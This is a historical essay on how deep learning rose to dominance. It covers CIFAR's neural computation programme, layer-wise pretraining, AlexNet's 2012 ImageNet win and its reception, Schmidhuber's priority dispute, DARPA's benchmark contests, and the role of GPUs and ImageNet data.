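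In 2012 Google researchers, working with Ng, trained a network on 16,000 processors using images from YouTube videos, and one of its units came to respond to cats. CIFAR displays an image from this experiment among the highlights of its programme. CIFAR has some claim to credit because Ng was an NCAP member, but the experiment needed hardware far beyond NCAP's budget.

### Training one layer at a time

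The community's best-known technical result from these years addressed the old problem of training networks with many layers. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to train a deep network one layer at a time, mostly without labels. They called this kind of network a deep belief network.

The building block is a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has a layer of visible units for the data and a layer of hidden units. Each visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer do not connect to each other. Suppose that every unit is either on (1) or off (0). The machine assigns each combination of visible values *v* and hidden values *h* an energy:

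*E*(*v*, *h*) = −Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ − Σ *b*ⱼ*h*ⱼ − Σ *v*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ*h*ⱼ

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between visible unit *i* and hidden unit *j*, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ set how readily each unit switches on. The probability of a combination is proportional to e^(−*E*), so lower energy means higher probability. Given an image, hidden unit *j* switches on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *b*ⱼ + Σ *v*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ. The same rule works from hidden units to visible ones, so the hidden units can generate an image.

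Training tries to make real images probable. The ideal change to each weight is proportional to a difference between two averages:

⟨*v*ᵢ*h*ⱼ⟩ for real data − ⟨*v*ᵢ*h*ⱼ⟩ for the machine's own inventions

The first average is how often the two units are on together when the machine is given real images. The second is how often they are on together when the machine runs freely, and it is slow to estimate because the machine needs many steps to settle. Hinton had published a shortcut in 2002, two years before NCAP began. The machine sets its hidden units from a real image, uses them to reconstruct the image, and sets them again from the reconstruction. The second average then comes from this reconstruction. The weights shift to favour the real image over the imperfect reconstruction.

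Once the first machine has learned, its weights stay fixed and its hidden values become the data for a second machine, which learns patterns among the first one's patterns. A third machine can be added in the same way. Hinton, Osindero and Teh proved that, under certain conditions, each new layer can raise a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the training data. Finally, training with labels adjusts the weights of the whole stack. These weights already capture much of the structure of the images, so they are a far better starting point than random weights.

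Their network misclassified 1.25 percent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, narrowly beating a support vector machine (1.4 percent) and ordinary backpropagation (about 1.5 percent). None of the three used any information about how the pixels are arranged. An earlier network by Simard and colleagues, which did use that information, had made far fewer errors. The 2006 result impressed people mainly because it suggested that deep networks could be trained after all.

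The method also spread quickly. By the end of the year, Bengio's group in Montreal and LeCun's in New York had presented related methods at NIPS, using different building blocks. This is probably the clearest sign of what NCAP contributed. Three of its members' groups were working on the same problem, and each could build on the others' results within months. They might have done so anyway, since their leaders had known each other for years, but regular meetings must have helped.

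### The bet that did not decide the contest

Layer-by-layer training had one important practical success in 2009, when Hinton's students used it in speech recognition work that brought neural networks to the attention of large companies. The method then lost its importance surprisingly fast, because researchers, several of them in NCAP members' laboratories, found better ways to choose the starting weights and simpler units that pass error signals back more reliably. With these changes and enough labelled data, ordinary backpropagation could train a deep network from scratch.

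AlexNet's main contest results in 2012 came from ordinary training of this kind on labelled images. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that they had left out training without labels to keep their experiments simple, although they expected it to help. So AlexNet won over computer vision researchers without the programme's favourite technique. No one has shown that its success owed much to the new insights into the brain that NCAP had promised.

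NCAP arguably slowed its members down. Malik's complaint about the effort spent on unlabelled data applies to the years of the programme as well as to earlier ones. If its members had concentrated on large labelled datasets and faster chips from 2006, they might have produced something like AlexNet sooner. But this would have been harder than it looks in hindsight, because ImageNet, the largest labelled collection, did not appear until 2009. The broader idea of learning from unlabelled data also proved useful later. Language models now learn first from huge amounts of unlabelled text, though by predicting the next word and not by stacking Boltzmann machines.

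The community outlasted its technique because its members had united around the belief that networks should learn their own representations of data, which left them free to replace one training method with another. CIFAR's five-year terms suited such a change, since the programme was not committed to producing a deep belief network.

### How good is the evidence for CIFAR's importance?

CIFAR makes large claims for itself. *Our Story* credits it with "kickstarting the revolution in artificial intelligence". *Turing Award honours CIFAR’s ‘pioneers of AI’* (Farrow, 2019), an article for the institute's website, repeats Hinton's judgement that the programme was "crucial" because it put the best people in contact with each other. The remark first appeared in CIFAR's magazine.

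Hinton's testimony deserves weight because he knows better than almost anyone how useful the meetings were. But he led the programme, and CIFAR has an interest in publishing praise from its most famous fellow. He shared the credit more widely in slides on the University of Toronto's website, where he attributed Canada's role in the AI revolution to government-funded research through both NSERC and CIFAR.

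The government's evaluations are more independent, but they can't settle the question either. ISED's 2017 evaluation warns that most projects CIFAR supports have several funders, which makes it difficult to say what CIFAR itself achieved. The 2022 evaluation asked researchers what would have happened without CIFAR's money. Of the 160 who answered, 38 (24 percent) said their research would not have taken place. On a related question, 100 of 163 said their research might have gone ahead but its scope, quality or timing would have suffered. 114 of 165 thought belonging to CIFAR had a moderate or major influence on their success in getting other grants.

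If NCAP was typical, its members would mostly have carried on with somewhat less money and fewer collaborators. But the survey covered all of CIFAR's programmes between 2016 and 2021, well after the period in question, and only 30 percent of those surveyed replied. The respondents had benefited from CIFAR and had little reason to call its money unnecessary.

Selection bias is also a problem, because CIFAR backs many ambitious groups (14 programmes at the time of the 2017 evaluation) and naturally talks most about the ones that succeeded. Its first AI programme also had Hinton as a fellow, similar hopes and a similar funding model, but nothing like the events of 2012 followed. The funding model alone therefore can't explain the success of the later programme, which also had cheap computing and large datasets that weren't available to the first.

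### Neural networks without NCAP

Several of the essential ideas came from elsewhere. Backpropagation and the image recognition networks that LeCun developed at Bell Labs both date from well before NCAP. Microsoft, Google and IBM had speech groups with their own data, engineers and computers, and once Hinton's students had shown promising results, these companies had strong commercial reasons to pursue them.

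The best evidence that neural networks could advance without NCAP comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, which was not part of the programme. In 2010 his group trained large networks on graphics chips with plain backpropagation and no layer-by-layer pretraining, and reached 0.35 percent error on MNIST. The next year one of its networks beat human volunteers at recognising traffic signs in a contest. Both results came before AlexNet, which relied on much the same combination of labelled data, graphics chips and plain backpropagation.

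Even the programme's own successes drew on this work. CIFAR's selection of papers from the programme includes a 2013 speech recognition paper by Alex Graves, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Hinton. Graves had trained with Schmidhuber before coming to Toronto as a CIFAR junior fellow, and the paper's network used a type of memory unit that Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had introduced in 1997. CIFAR's funding helped here by bringing a researcher and a technique from one isolated group to another.

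Without NCAP, Hinton would most likely still have been a professor in Toronto with NSERC grants and talented students, and LeCun and Bengio would also have had their posts. ImageNet and graphics chips would have existed too, since CIFAR produced neither. Somebody would probably have combined them with a large neural network by the mid-2010s, possibly the same three people in the same year.

The larger difference would probably have come afterwards. In 2012 companies and universities suddenly wanted people who knew how to train deep networks, but very few did. NCAP had increased their number, introduced them to each other and given some of them several years of practice. With fewer such people, other researchers would have taken longer to reproduce the results and extend them to new problems. Canada would also have had a weaker claim to lead the field, and without Hinton's earlier fellowship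 it might have had none.

The programme's low cost is a slightly misleading guide for other funders. About C$1 million a year achieved a lot because universities already paid the members' salaries and research councils already supported their laboratories. The same sum would do much less for researchers who first needed jobs, and it would not have bought the computers, the labelled images or a contest that neural networks could win.

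## Why did the 2012 ImageNet result convert computer vision?

Computer vision researchers set up the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge in 2010 to compare their own systems. After AlexNet, a neural network, won in 2012, most of them switched to neural networks within about two years. Little in AlexNet was new, but it persuaded researchers because it won by a wide margin on a test they already trusted, and because sceptics could repeat the result and then use the same network to improve their own work.

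### A test with hidden answers

ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs, and the contest used part of it. The 2012 training set had 1,281,167 photographs in 1,000 categories, with at least 732 in each, according to the organisers' slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012). The categories included geysers, ladles and 130 kinds of dog and other canines.

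After training, each team had to label 100,000 new photographs. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the organisers kept the correct labels secret and revealed the scores only when the competition closed. This made it hard to tune a system to the test, deliberately or by accident. Each photograph had one official label but might show several objects, so a system could make five guesses. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matched the label.

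The winning error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. Both winners relied on hand-designed features, such as a summary of which way the edges run in each patch of an image. A support vector machine then learned to classify the images from these features. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who led ImageNet, found the progress so slight that she began to wonder whether the dataset was too hard for the available methods, according to Understanding AI.

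### How AlexNet worked

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's graduate students, entered the 2012 contest with Hinton under the team name SuperVision. Their entry, now known as AlexNet, was a convolutional network, the type LeCun had developed to read digits. Each unit in a convolutional layer receives input from a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share the same weights, so the layer can detect a pattern wherever it occurs. AlexNet's first layer searches a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels for 96 such patterns, each 11 pixels square. The next layers search for combinations of those patterns.

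AlexNet has eight learned layers, the first five of which are convolutional. In the other three, each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and the last layer produces a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The network has 60 million parameters, about 1,000 times as many as the network that LeCun and colleagues described in 1998.

A network of this size was slow to train. The usual units of the time passed their total input through an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat at both ends. Where the curve is flat, a change in the weights barely changes the output, so backpropagation adjusts the weights only slightly. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which output zero if the total is negative and the total itself otherwise. Their slope is 1 for every positive total, however large. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with these units reached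 a 25 percent training error six times faster than one with S-shaped units, as Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

The team also wrote fast code for graphics cards. One card had too little memory, so they split the network between two. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the photographs.

The network was so large that even 1.2 million examples were too few to keep it from fitting its training photographs too closely. The team's main protection was dropout, which Hinton's group had recently introduced. Each time the network processes a training example, dropout switches off about half the units in the first two fully connected layers at random. No unit can then depend on any particular other unit, so each must learn something that is useful in many combinations. After training, all the units stay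 on and the network halves their outputs to compensate. The team also trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, which multiplied the number of examples by 2,048, although many of these were nearly identical.

### What the 15.3 percent was made of

AlexNet's best-known result is a top-5 error of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. AlexNet therefore made 42 percent fewer mistakes. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, write that its accuracy was 41 percent higher than the runner-up's, but this confuses accuracy with error. AlexNet's accuracy was 84.7 percent, about 15 percent higher than the runner-up's 73.8 percent.

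The team reached 15.3 percent error by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on ImageNet's full collection of 15 million photographs. Its best entry using only the contest's data averaged five networks.

| Entry | Top-5 error | Mistakes per 1,000 | Reduction from runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up (several classifiers averaged) | 26.2% | 262 | |
| One network | 18.2% | 182 | 31% |
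| Five networks averaged | 16.4% | 164 | 37% |
| Seven networks averaged, two with extra data | 15.3% | 153 | 42% |

The single network's figure comes from a separate set of photographs with public labels, on which the team's scores were within 0.1 points of its test scores. The fairest comparison is probably 16.4 against 26.2 percent, since the Tokyo team also averaged several classifiers, but even one network would have won easily. Russakovsky and colleagues list 16.4 percent in their main results and mention the 15.3 percent separately.

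The other entries show how unusual this margin was. The second, third and fourth teams had errors of 26.2, 27.0 and 27.1 percent, all within a single point. Without AlexNet, the winning error would have been slightly higher than in 2011, though new test photographs each year make such small differences hard to interpret. The Toronto team also won the contest's second task, marking where an object was, with an error of 34.2 percent against 50.0 percent for Oxford.

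AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, part of a research project on sudden jumps in technology, compares the result with earlier progress. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011. In 2012 AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points, to 16.4 percent. At the earlier rate, that would have taken about four years, so AlexNet was roughly three years ahead of the trend. By other measures of the trend, it was up to six years ahead. These estimates are rough because only two earlier contests had taken place, but they suggest a large advance that the old methods might eventually have matched.

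### The workshop in Florence

Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher who had doubted neural networks, once told Hinton that other vision researchers would change their minds only if they saw results on the real-world datasets they used themselves, rather than on toy datasets such as MNIST. Malik likes to think that this conversation helped inspire AlexNet.

The organisers presented the 2012 results that October at a workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision in Florence. Li, who had a baby at home in California, had planned to skip the workshop but changed her mind when she saw the scores. The Toronto team was the last of the three invited teams to speak. The room was packed, and half an hour of discussion followed.

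An anonymous vision researcher described the session to Cardon and colleagues in a 2018 interview. Somebody asked Krizhevsky whether the network would still work if the image shifted. Krizhevsky did not understand the question, and LeCun answered it from the back of the room. Li then asked LeCun whether these networks differed fundamentally from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun happily replied that they were exactly the same. The details may be unreliable, because the researcher was speaking six years later and quoted error rates that do not match the official ones. But Understanding AI also describes a triumphant LeCun, who stood up after the talk and said, "This is proof."

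Malik, who was in the room, recalls that everyone was impressed but disagreed about how general the result was. The main doubt was whether it would extend to object detection, in which a system must find and label every object in a scene instead of naming one object per photograph. People also wondered whether other groups could reproduce the result, or whether it depended on a lucky combination of settings. Nobody could prove that training would reach good weights, so the next large network might get stuck at bad ones.

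Some objected that the winning system was a black box. According to the anonymous researcher, a newcomer had used it to beat the leading figures in vision, who had spent ten years refining features whose purpose they could explain.

The organisers were cautious in their slides. They listed a different promising technique for each year from 2010 to 2012, with convolutional networks as the latest, and asked whether to hold the contest again in 2013.

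### How the doubters tested it

Reproducibility was the easiest question to settle. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) rebuilt AlexNet with software based on the Toronto team's and reached an error of 18.1 percent with one network, against the original 18.2. They cut this to 16.5 percent by changing the first two layers. Training took about 12 days on a single graphics card, the same model the Toronto team had used. Zeiler and Fergus worked at New York University, as LeCun did, so they were already sympathetic to the approach. But their success made luck an unlikely explanation for the original result and suggested that training could find good weights more than once.

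They also tested whether what the network had learned was useful beyond the contest. They kept its first seven layers fixed and retrained only the last one on other collections of photographs. On Caltech-256, a standard set of 256 object categories, accuracy was 74.2 percent, against 55.2 percent for the best earlier method. Training the whole network on Caltech-256 alone gave only 38.8 percent, so the advantage came from what it had learned on ImageNet. On PASCAL VOC, a European benchmark of everyday scenes, their system scored 79.0 percent at naming the objects in an image, below the best existing system's 82.2 percent. A sceptic in early 2013 could therefore still argue that neural networks did best on pictures like ImageNet's, in which one object usually dominates.

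The most important test came from Malik's own university. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, set out to answer the question that, by their account, people had "vigorously debated" in Florence: how far would AlexNet's success carry over to object detection on PASCAL VOC? Malik was one of the four authors, all at the University of California, Berkeley. Their system, R-CNN, works in four steps:

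1. An existing vision algorithm proposes about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object.
2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region into a square of 227 by 227 pixels.
3. A copy of AlexNet turns each square into a list of 4,096 numbers that describe its contents.
4. A support vector machine for each category (one for cats, one for buses and so on) scores the list, and R-CNN discards regions that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring one.

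PASCAL VOC had far too few labelled objects to train a network of AlexNet's size. The Berkeley team therefore trained their network on ImageNet first, then continued training it on PASCAL's images. This second stage raised the score by 8 points.

The usual score for detection is mean average precision, which is higher when a system finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. Scores had improved slowly from 2010 to 2012. On the 2010 version of the test, R-CNN scored 53.7 percent, compared with 40.4 percent for the best other system. The most informative comparison is with an earlier system that used the same method for proposing regions but described them with hand-designed features. It scored 35.1 percent, while R-CNN scored 50.2 percent even without a final step that corrects the position of each box. Some of this gain came from ImageNet's photographs, which the older system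 had not used, but that did little to help the sceptics' case, because a network trained to name objects in one collection had turned out to be the best available tool for finding them in another.

The 2013 ImageNet contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined, and the great majority used convolutional networks. Two teams that had lost to Toronto in 2012 now beat its 16.4 percent error. Oxford's group cut its error from 27.0 to 15.2 percent, and Amsterdam's from 29.6 to 14.3 percent. In 2014 nearly every team used convolutional networks, and the winning error was 6.7 percent. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error was down to 2.25 percent by 2017, against about 5 percent for a trained person, and that the organisers retired the classification task.

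Vision researchers got much less of an explanation than they had asked for in Florence, but most of them switched to deep learning anyway. They got some reassurance from Zeiler and Fergus, who called the lack of insight into these networks "deeply unsatisfactory" and developed a way to display the patterns that excite each layer. Early layers responded to corners and edges, and later ones to dogs' faces or keyboards. Zeiler and Fergus also covered part of a photograph with a grey square. The probability of the correct label dropped sharply when the square hid the object, which meant that the network was not merely guessing from the background.

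### Earlier victories that moved fewer people

Schmidhuber's laboratory had already won the 2011 traffic sign contest, in which networks built by Dan Cireşan and colleagues sorted German signs into 43 types. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, in *Man vs. Computer*, the organisers' report, give these results for the final:

| Entrant | Correct | Mistakes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cireşan's team (convolutional networks) | 99.46% | 5 |
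| Best human volunteer | 99.22% | 8 |
| Average human volunteer | 98.84% | 12 |
| LeCun's team (convolutional network) | 98.31% | 17 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 96.14% | 39 |
| Simple linear method | 95.68% | 43 |

In 2011, Cireşan's networks made 86 percent fewer mistakes than the best method that was not a neural network, a relative margin twice AlexNet's. Vision researchers did not switch to neural networks that year, so a large margin alone was not enough to convert them.

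The contest was poorly suited to changing minds. It took place at a conference on neural networks, where a win for neural networks challenged nobody's position. The dataset was new, so no established group had a reputation that depended on it. Traffic signs are unusually easy to classify, since they are designed to be recognised at a glance, and the organisers had already cropped each image to show one sign. A linear method that needed little computing got more than 95 percent right. Stallkamp and colleagues called this result "striking" and pointed out that convolutional networks needed far more computing, a drawback in a car. A sceptic could accept the results and still expect neural networks to fail on ordinary photographs.

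The lead over other neural networks was also less secure than the final suggests. In the first round, held online, Cireşan's team scored 98.98 percent and LeCun's 98.97, according to the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*. Two rival groups had thus independently reached about the same level with convolutional networks well before AlexNet, though this hardly affects the comparison with other methods.

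Deep learning also had early success in speech recognition, where work by Hinton's students in 2009 already ran on graphics chips. Hinton presented the work at a conference that year and, by his own account, told a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia's graphics cards. The results persuaded speech researchers and companies, who could measure the gain on their own recordings. Vision researchers had no such reason to change, because a better speech recogniser did not help them recognise objects in photographs.

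### Schmidhuber's objection

Schmidhuber thinks the usual story gives AlexNet and its makers too much credit. His *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* (2015) responds to a review article by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, which said that mainstream researchers in vision and machine learning had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks before 2012. He replies that his group's networks had already won the traffic sign contest and broken several records, that other convolutional networks had won contests since 2009, and that AlexNet was "very similar" to his group's 2011 system. Schmidhuber and the three reviewers all had an obvious interest in the matter.

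Schmidhuber is mostly right about novelty. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, a February 2012 report by Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, describes distorting the training images to create more examples and averaging the predictions of several convolutional networks. AlexNet's makers did both too, and cited the group's work. Li and Krishna's statement that a team first applied a convolutional network to object recognition in 2012 is therefore wrong. Cireşan and colleagues had even worked at a similar scale in one respect, with nearly a million Chinese characters in 3,755 classes, on which they cut the best previous error from 10.01 to 6.5 percent.

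AlexNet had some features that the 2011 system lacked. The earlier system used S-shaped activation functions and no dropout, and its input images were 48 by 48 pixels, while AlexNet's had about 22 times as many pixels. Getting a network to classify large, cluttered photographs into 1,000 categories was a considerable engineering achievement, but it extended a known method, as LeCun implied in his answer to Li in Florence.

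Schmidhuber is only partly right about exclusion. His examples show that convolutional networks were winning contests, but mostly in specialised areas such as traffic signs and images of cells. They do not show that the leading vision groups had begun to use these networks, and no team had entered a deep neural network in the ImageNet contest before 2012. But a major computer vision conference published the paper by Cireşan and colleagues in 2012, at about the time LeCun's group was complaining of rejection. Vision researchers were unconvinced by neural networks but had not abandoned them, and a good enough result on the right data was able to change their minds quickly.

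### What makes a result convert people

If the 2011 and 2012 systems were so similar, technique cannot explain why only the 2012 system converted computer vision. The clearest difference is that it won the ImageNet contest, which leading vision groups already treated as a fair measure of progress. Those groups had entered the contest themselves and published papers about their scores, so they could not dismiss it after losing without also dismissing their own earlier successes.

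The size of the margin also mattered, though it had not been enough by itself in 2011. The 2012 winner led by ten points, which left the established teams little hope of catching up by refining their features. Those teams were so close together that a lead of one or two points would have looked like an ordinary good year, and one they could hope to match.

Public code then made the claim easy to check. The Toronto team released its software, and the Berkeley group used Caffe, a free program that included a version of AlexNet. A doctoral student with a gaming card could test the method in a couple of weeks, without having to trust Hinton. Independent groups did so within about a year, early enough for their results to shape the next contest.

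The field probably changed so quickly mainly because the method benefited whoever adopted it. Oxford and Amsterdam nearly halved their error rates by switching, and they didn't have to accept Hinton's ideas about the brain or give up anything for the good of the discipline. Vision researchers could even keep some of their expertise, since R-CNN used an existing algorithm to propose regions and support vector machines to classify them. But they did give up most of their hand-designed features and, with them, the principle that a vision system's designers should understand how it works. Many had defended that principle for years, but it was hard to keep when a rival who ignored it could get a much better score.

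## How much did hardware, data and benchmarks do?

AlexNet won a contest that computer vision researchers had set up. It was trained on photographs they had collected, using chips Nvidia had designed for video games. Neural network researchers supplied none of these, so some accounts of deep learning's rise give them little credit. These accounts are probably right that neural networks could not have won much earlier, whatever their advocates did. But they understate the work of turning gaming chips and photographs into a winning system.

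### Accuracy as the ruling value

The fullest account of this kind is *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, by Bernard Koch and David Peterson. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, including the officials who introduced benchmarks to AI. They also read the archive of Edward Feigenbaum, a leading figure in symbolic AI, and old editorials in AI Magazine. Finally, they searched for keywords linked to five approaches in 90,000 papers published by 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018, and estimated how quickly papers on each approach appeared.

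The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while the number on other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson write that the other approaches "effectively faded away", which is a little strong, since they also say that millions of data scientists still use the older tools.

They argue that by 2012, machine learning researchers valued predictive accuracy on benchmarks above everything else, and that deep learning then became the most accurate method because it gained more than its rivals from extra data and computing power. In their view, the change involved no major intellectual advance.

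### How a funder changed the rules

Accuracy had not always mattered so much. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the Pentagon's research agency (ARPA, later DARPA) gave two to three million dollars a year to leading AI researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, with few conditions. Some of its managers lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they judged researchers partly by how nervous they looked when speaking.

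Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into petrol. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a competition that would quickly show what the agency was getting for its money. Teams would transcribe recordings their systems had never processed. The team that got the most words right would receive the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

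Sears's colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon entered a system built on rules about language, and the company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model. This statistical method treats speech as the product of a sequence of hidden states, such as the parts of a spoken sound. It learns from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given noise. It can then calculate which words most probably produced a new recording. By Koch and Peterson's account, BBN won narrowly in 1987. In 1988, with five more teams invited, the statistical approach won decisively.

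The 1987 result was weaker evidence than this suggests. Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* records that in March 1987 the two teams reported results on different sets of 100 sentences. BBN's system, which was tuned to particular speakers, transcribed sentences from four people, while Carnegie Mellon's results covered ten. The teams also disagreed on what counted as a word. BBN's system produced "San Diego" as two words, while the official list had it as one. By June 1988 the organisers had a standard scoring program and a single set of 300 sentences from 12 speakers, so the second year's result deserves more weight.

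Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entries, told Koch and Peterson that linguists used to dismiss them as "dumb engineering". Part of the problem was that computers had been too slow and digital recordings too scarce to train models with so many adjustable numbers. Much as with AlexNet, a method that specialists looked down on won a shared test once it had enough data and computing power.

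Benchmarks existed before DARPA adopted them. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* traces the idea to the late 1950s and says it lay dormant through the 1970s. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, mention a pioneer, Bill Highleyman, who mailed his collection of handwritten characters to other researchers. DARPA contributed the money and authority to make people take part. One researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again", but other funding was scarce.

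DARPA's influence on research is arguably a better precedent for AI safety than AlexNet is. Many safety researchers want to change what counts as good work, and DARPA did that within a few years. But it was the main funder of a field that was short of money, and it wanted systems that were better at tasks with obvious military and commercial uses. Researchers with plenty of other funding could more easily have ignored it.

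### What benchmarks could and could not do

Benchmarks soon spread from speech to language processing, information retrieval and computer vision. Bell Labs researchers introduced MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in the early 1990s, and companies began to sponsor contests. Eventually, a paper almost had to report a record score to be published at the main conferences. But Sparck Jones (2001) pointed out in *Automatic language and information processing* that DARPA's laboratory evaluations rested on very strong assumptions.

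A score does settle some questions. For a model *f* and *n* test examples, the basic measure is

error = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is an example, *y*ᵢ is its correct label, and ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The result is simply the share of examples that the model gets wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which this is a good estimate of the model's error on new examples of the same kind: the examples are independent draws from one source, there are enough of them, and nobody used them to build the model. On ImageNet's 100,000 test photographs, chance would typically shift an error rate of 16 percent by no more than about a quarter of a percentage point. AlexNet's lead of about ten points was therefore not a fluke.

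Later tests on other collections of photographs mattered because the score alone could not show that neural networks were better at vision in general. A small lead is much weaker evidence than a large one. *Position* (2026) cites research showing that the ranking of methods often depends more on the choice of test set than on the methods themselves, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gain.

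Before 2012, researchers still cared about more than accuracy. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that needed little data could stand out. A benchmark table doesn't show that advantage. Theorists also valued simple models and guarantees about how well a method would perform.

These other values could influence which methods researchers chose because the leading methods were about equally accurate on the small datasets of the time. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, told Koch and Peterson that each family of methods was in fashion for a time. For about 25 years, then, benchmarks gave neural networks no lasting advantage, so the authority of benchmarks can't by itself explain why neural networks won.

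Benchmarks do explain how quickly the field changed once one method had pulled ahead. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, deep learning might have taken many more years to be accepted, or might still not be accepted. The second possibility seems unlikely, because speech recognition companies could measure the benefit of neural networks on their own recordings and would have kept using the networks whatever academics thought. Koch and Peterson can't say how long acceptance would have taken, because they have no similar field without benchmarks to compare with machine learning.

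### Chips built for games

A computer's main processor has a few powerful cores that work through long sequences of varied instructions. A graphics card has hundreds of simple cores that perform the same small calculation on different data, because a game must draw many parts of the screen at once.

Neural networks suit graphics cards because training them consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, and the network is processing 1,000 examples. For each example, the network multiplies every input by its weight for each unit, which makes a billion multiplications in total, none of which depends on the result of another.

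In late 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its graphics cards for other work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped to attract scientists who simulated the weather or searched for oil, and was not thinking of neural networks. Understanding AI reports that investors disliked the expense and that downloads of CUDA fell for three years after 2009. Hinton recommended Nvidia's products to a thousand researchers and then asked the company for a free card, but it refused.

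Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained restricted Boltzmann machines, the building blocks of Hinton's deep belief networks, on a gaming graphics card with 240 cores and on an ordinary two-core processor. The card was 12 to 72 times faster, with the greatest gains on the largest models. For a model with 45 million weights, the card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the processor took more than a day. Training a four-layer network with 100 million weights took about a day on the card instead of several weeks. The published deep belief networks they listed for comparison had fewer than 4 million weights.

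These gains required careful programming. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers on the card, the job took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5 percent of that time went on arithmetic and the rest on moving the numbers to and from the card. They therefore kept the network's weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large batches. They also reworked sparse coding, a method that describes each image as a combination of a few basic patterns, and made it 5 to 15 times faster. Other methods could therefore benefit from parallel computing too, though neural networks seem to have benefited most.

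### Photographs collected for any method

Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet in 2007, soon after she became a professor at Princeton. She had built Caltech 101, a set of 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had noticed that vision systems did better with larger and more varied training sets. Inspired by an estimate that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object, she set out to cover nearly all of them. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of English words, removing verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns to leave about 22,000 countable things.

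Li's team found candidate pictures through internet image searches, but people had to check them. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take Princeton undergraduates more than 18 years. The team cut the time to two years by using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. This also let them have three people look at each of the 14 million images in the final collection. Koch and Peterson note that the platform allowed researchers to pay less than the minimum wage, and that some have since expressed regret.

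Few people saw the point of ImageNet. A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far", and a 2009 conference accepted her paper only as a poster. But the doubters were vision researchers, and Li was not trying to help neural networks, which she recalls most people in her field thought of as museum pieces.

The first two ImageNet contests are the best evidence that data alone was not enough. Every team had access to the same photographs, and SVMs won both years with only modest progress. One likely reason is that these systems relied on features designed by hand, which extra photographs cannot improve. A neural network also learns its features, so it can make more use of extra examples. SVMs with kernels have another difficulty, because doubling the training set quadruples the number of pairs of examples to compare.

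### Luck or a predictable trend?

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them poorly. Processors had to fetch data from memory through a narrow channel, and multiplying large tables of numbers quickly overloaded it.

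Specialised machines might have helped neural networks, but in the 1980s companies and governments built them mainly for the logic programs of symbolic AI. A few groups made chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but these soon disappeared because each new version was expensive and there was no consumer market to pay for it. In Hooker's view, neural networks eventually succeeded through a fluke, when researchers repurposed graphics cards made for gaming.

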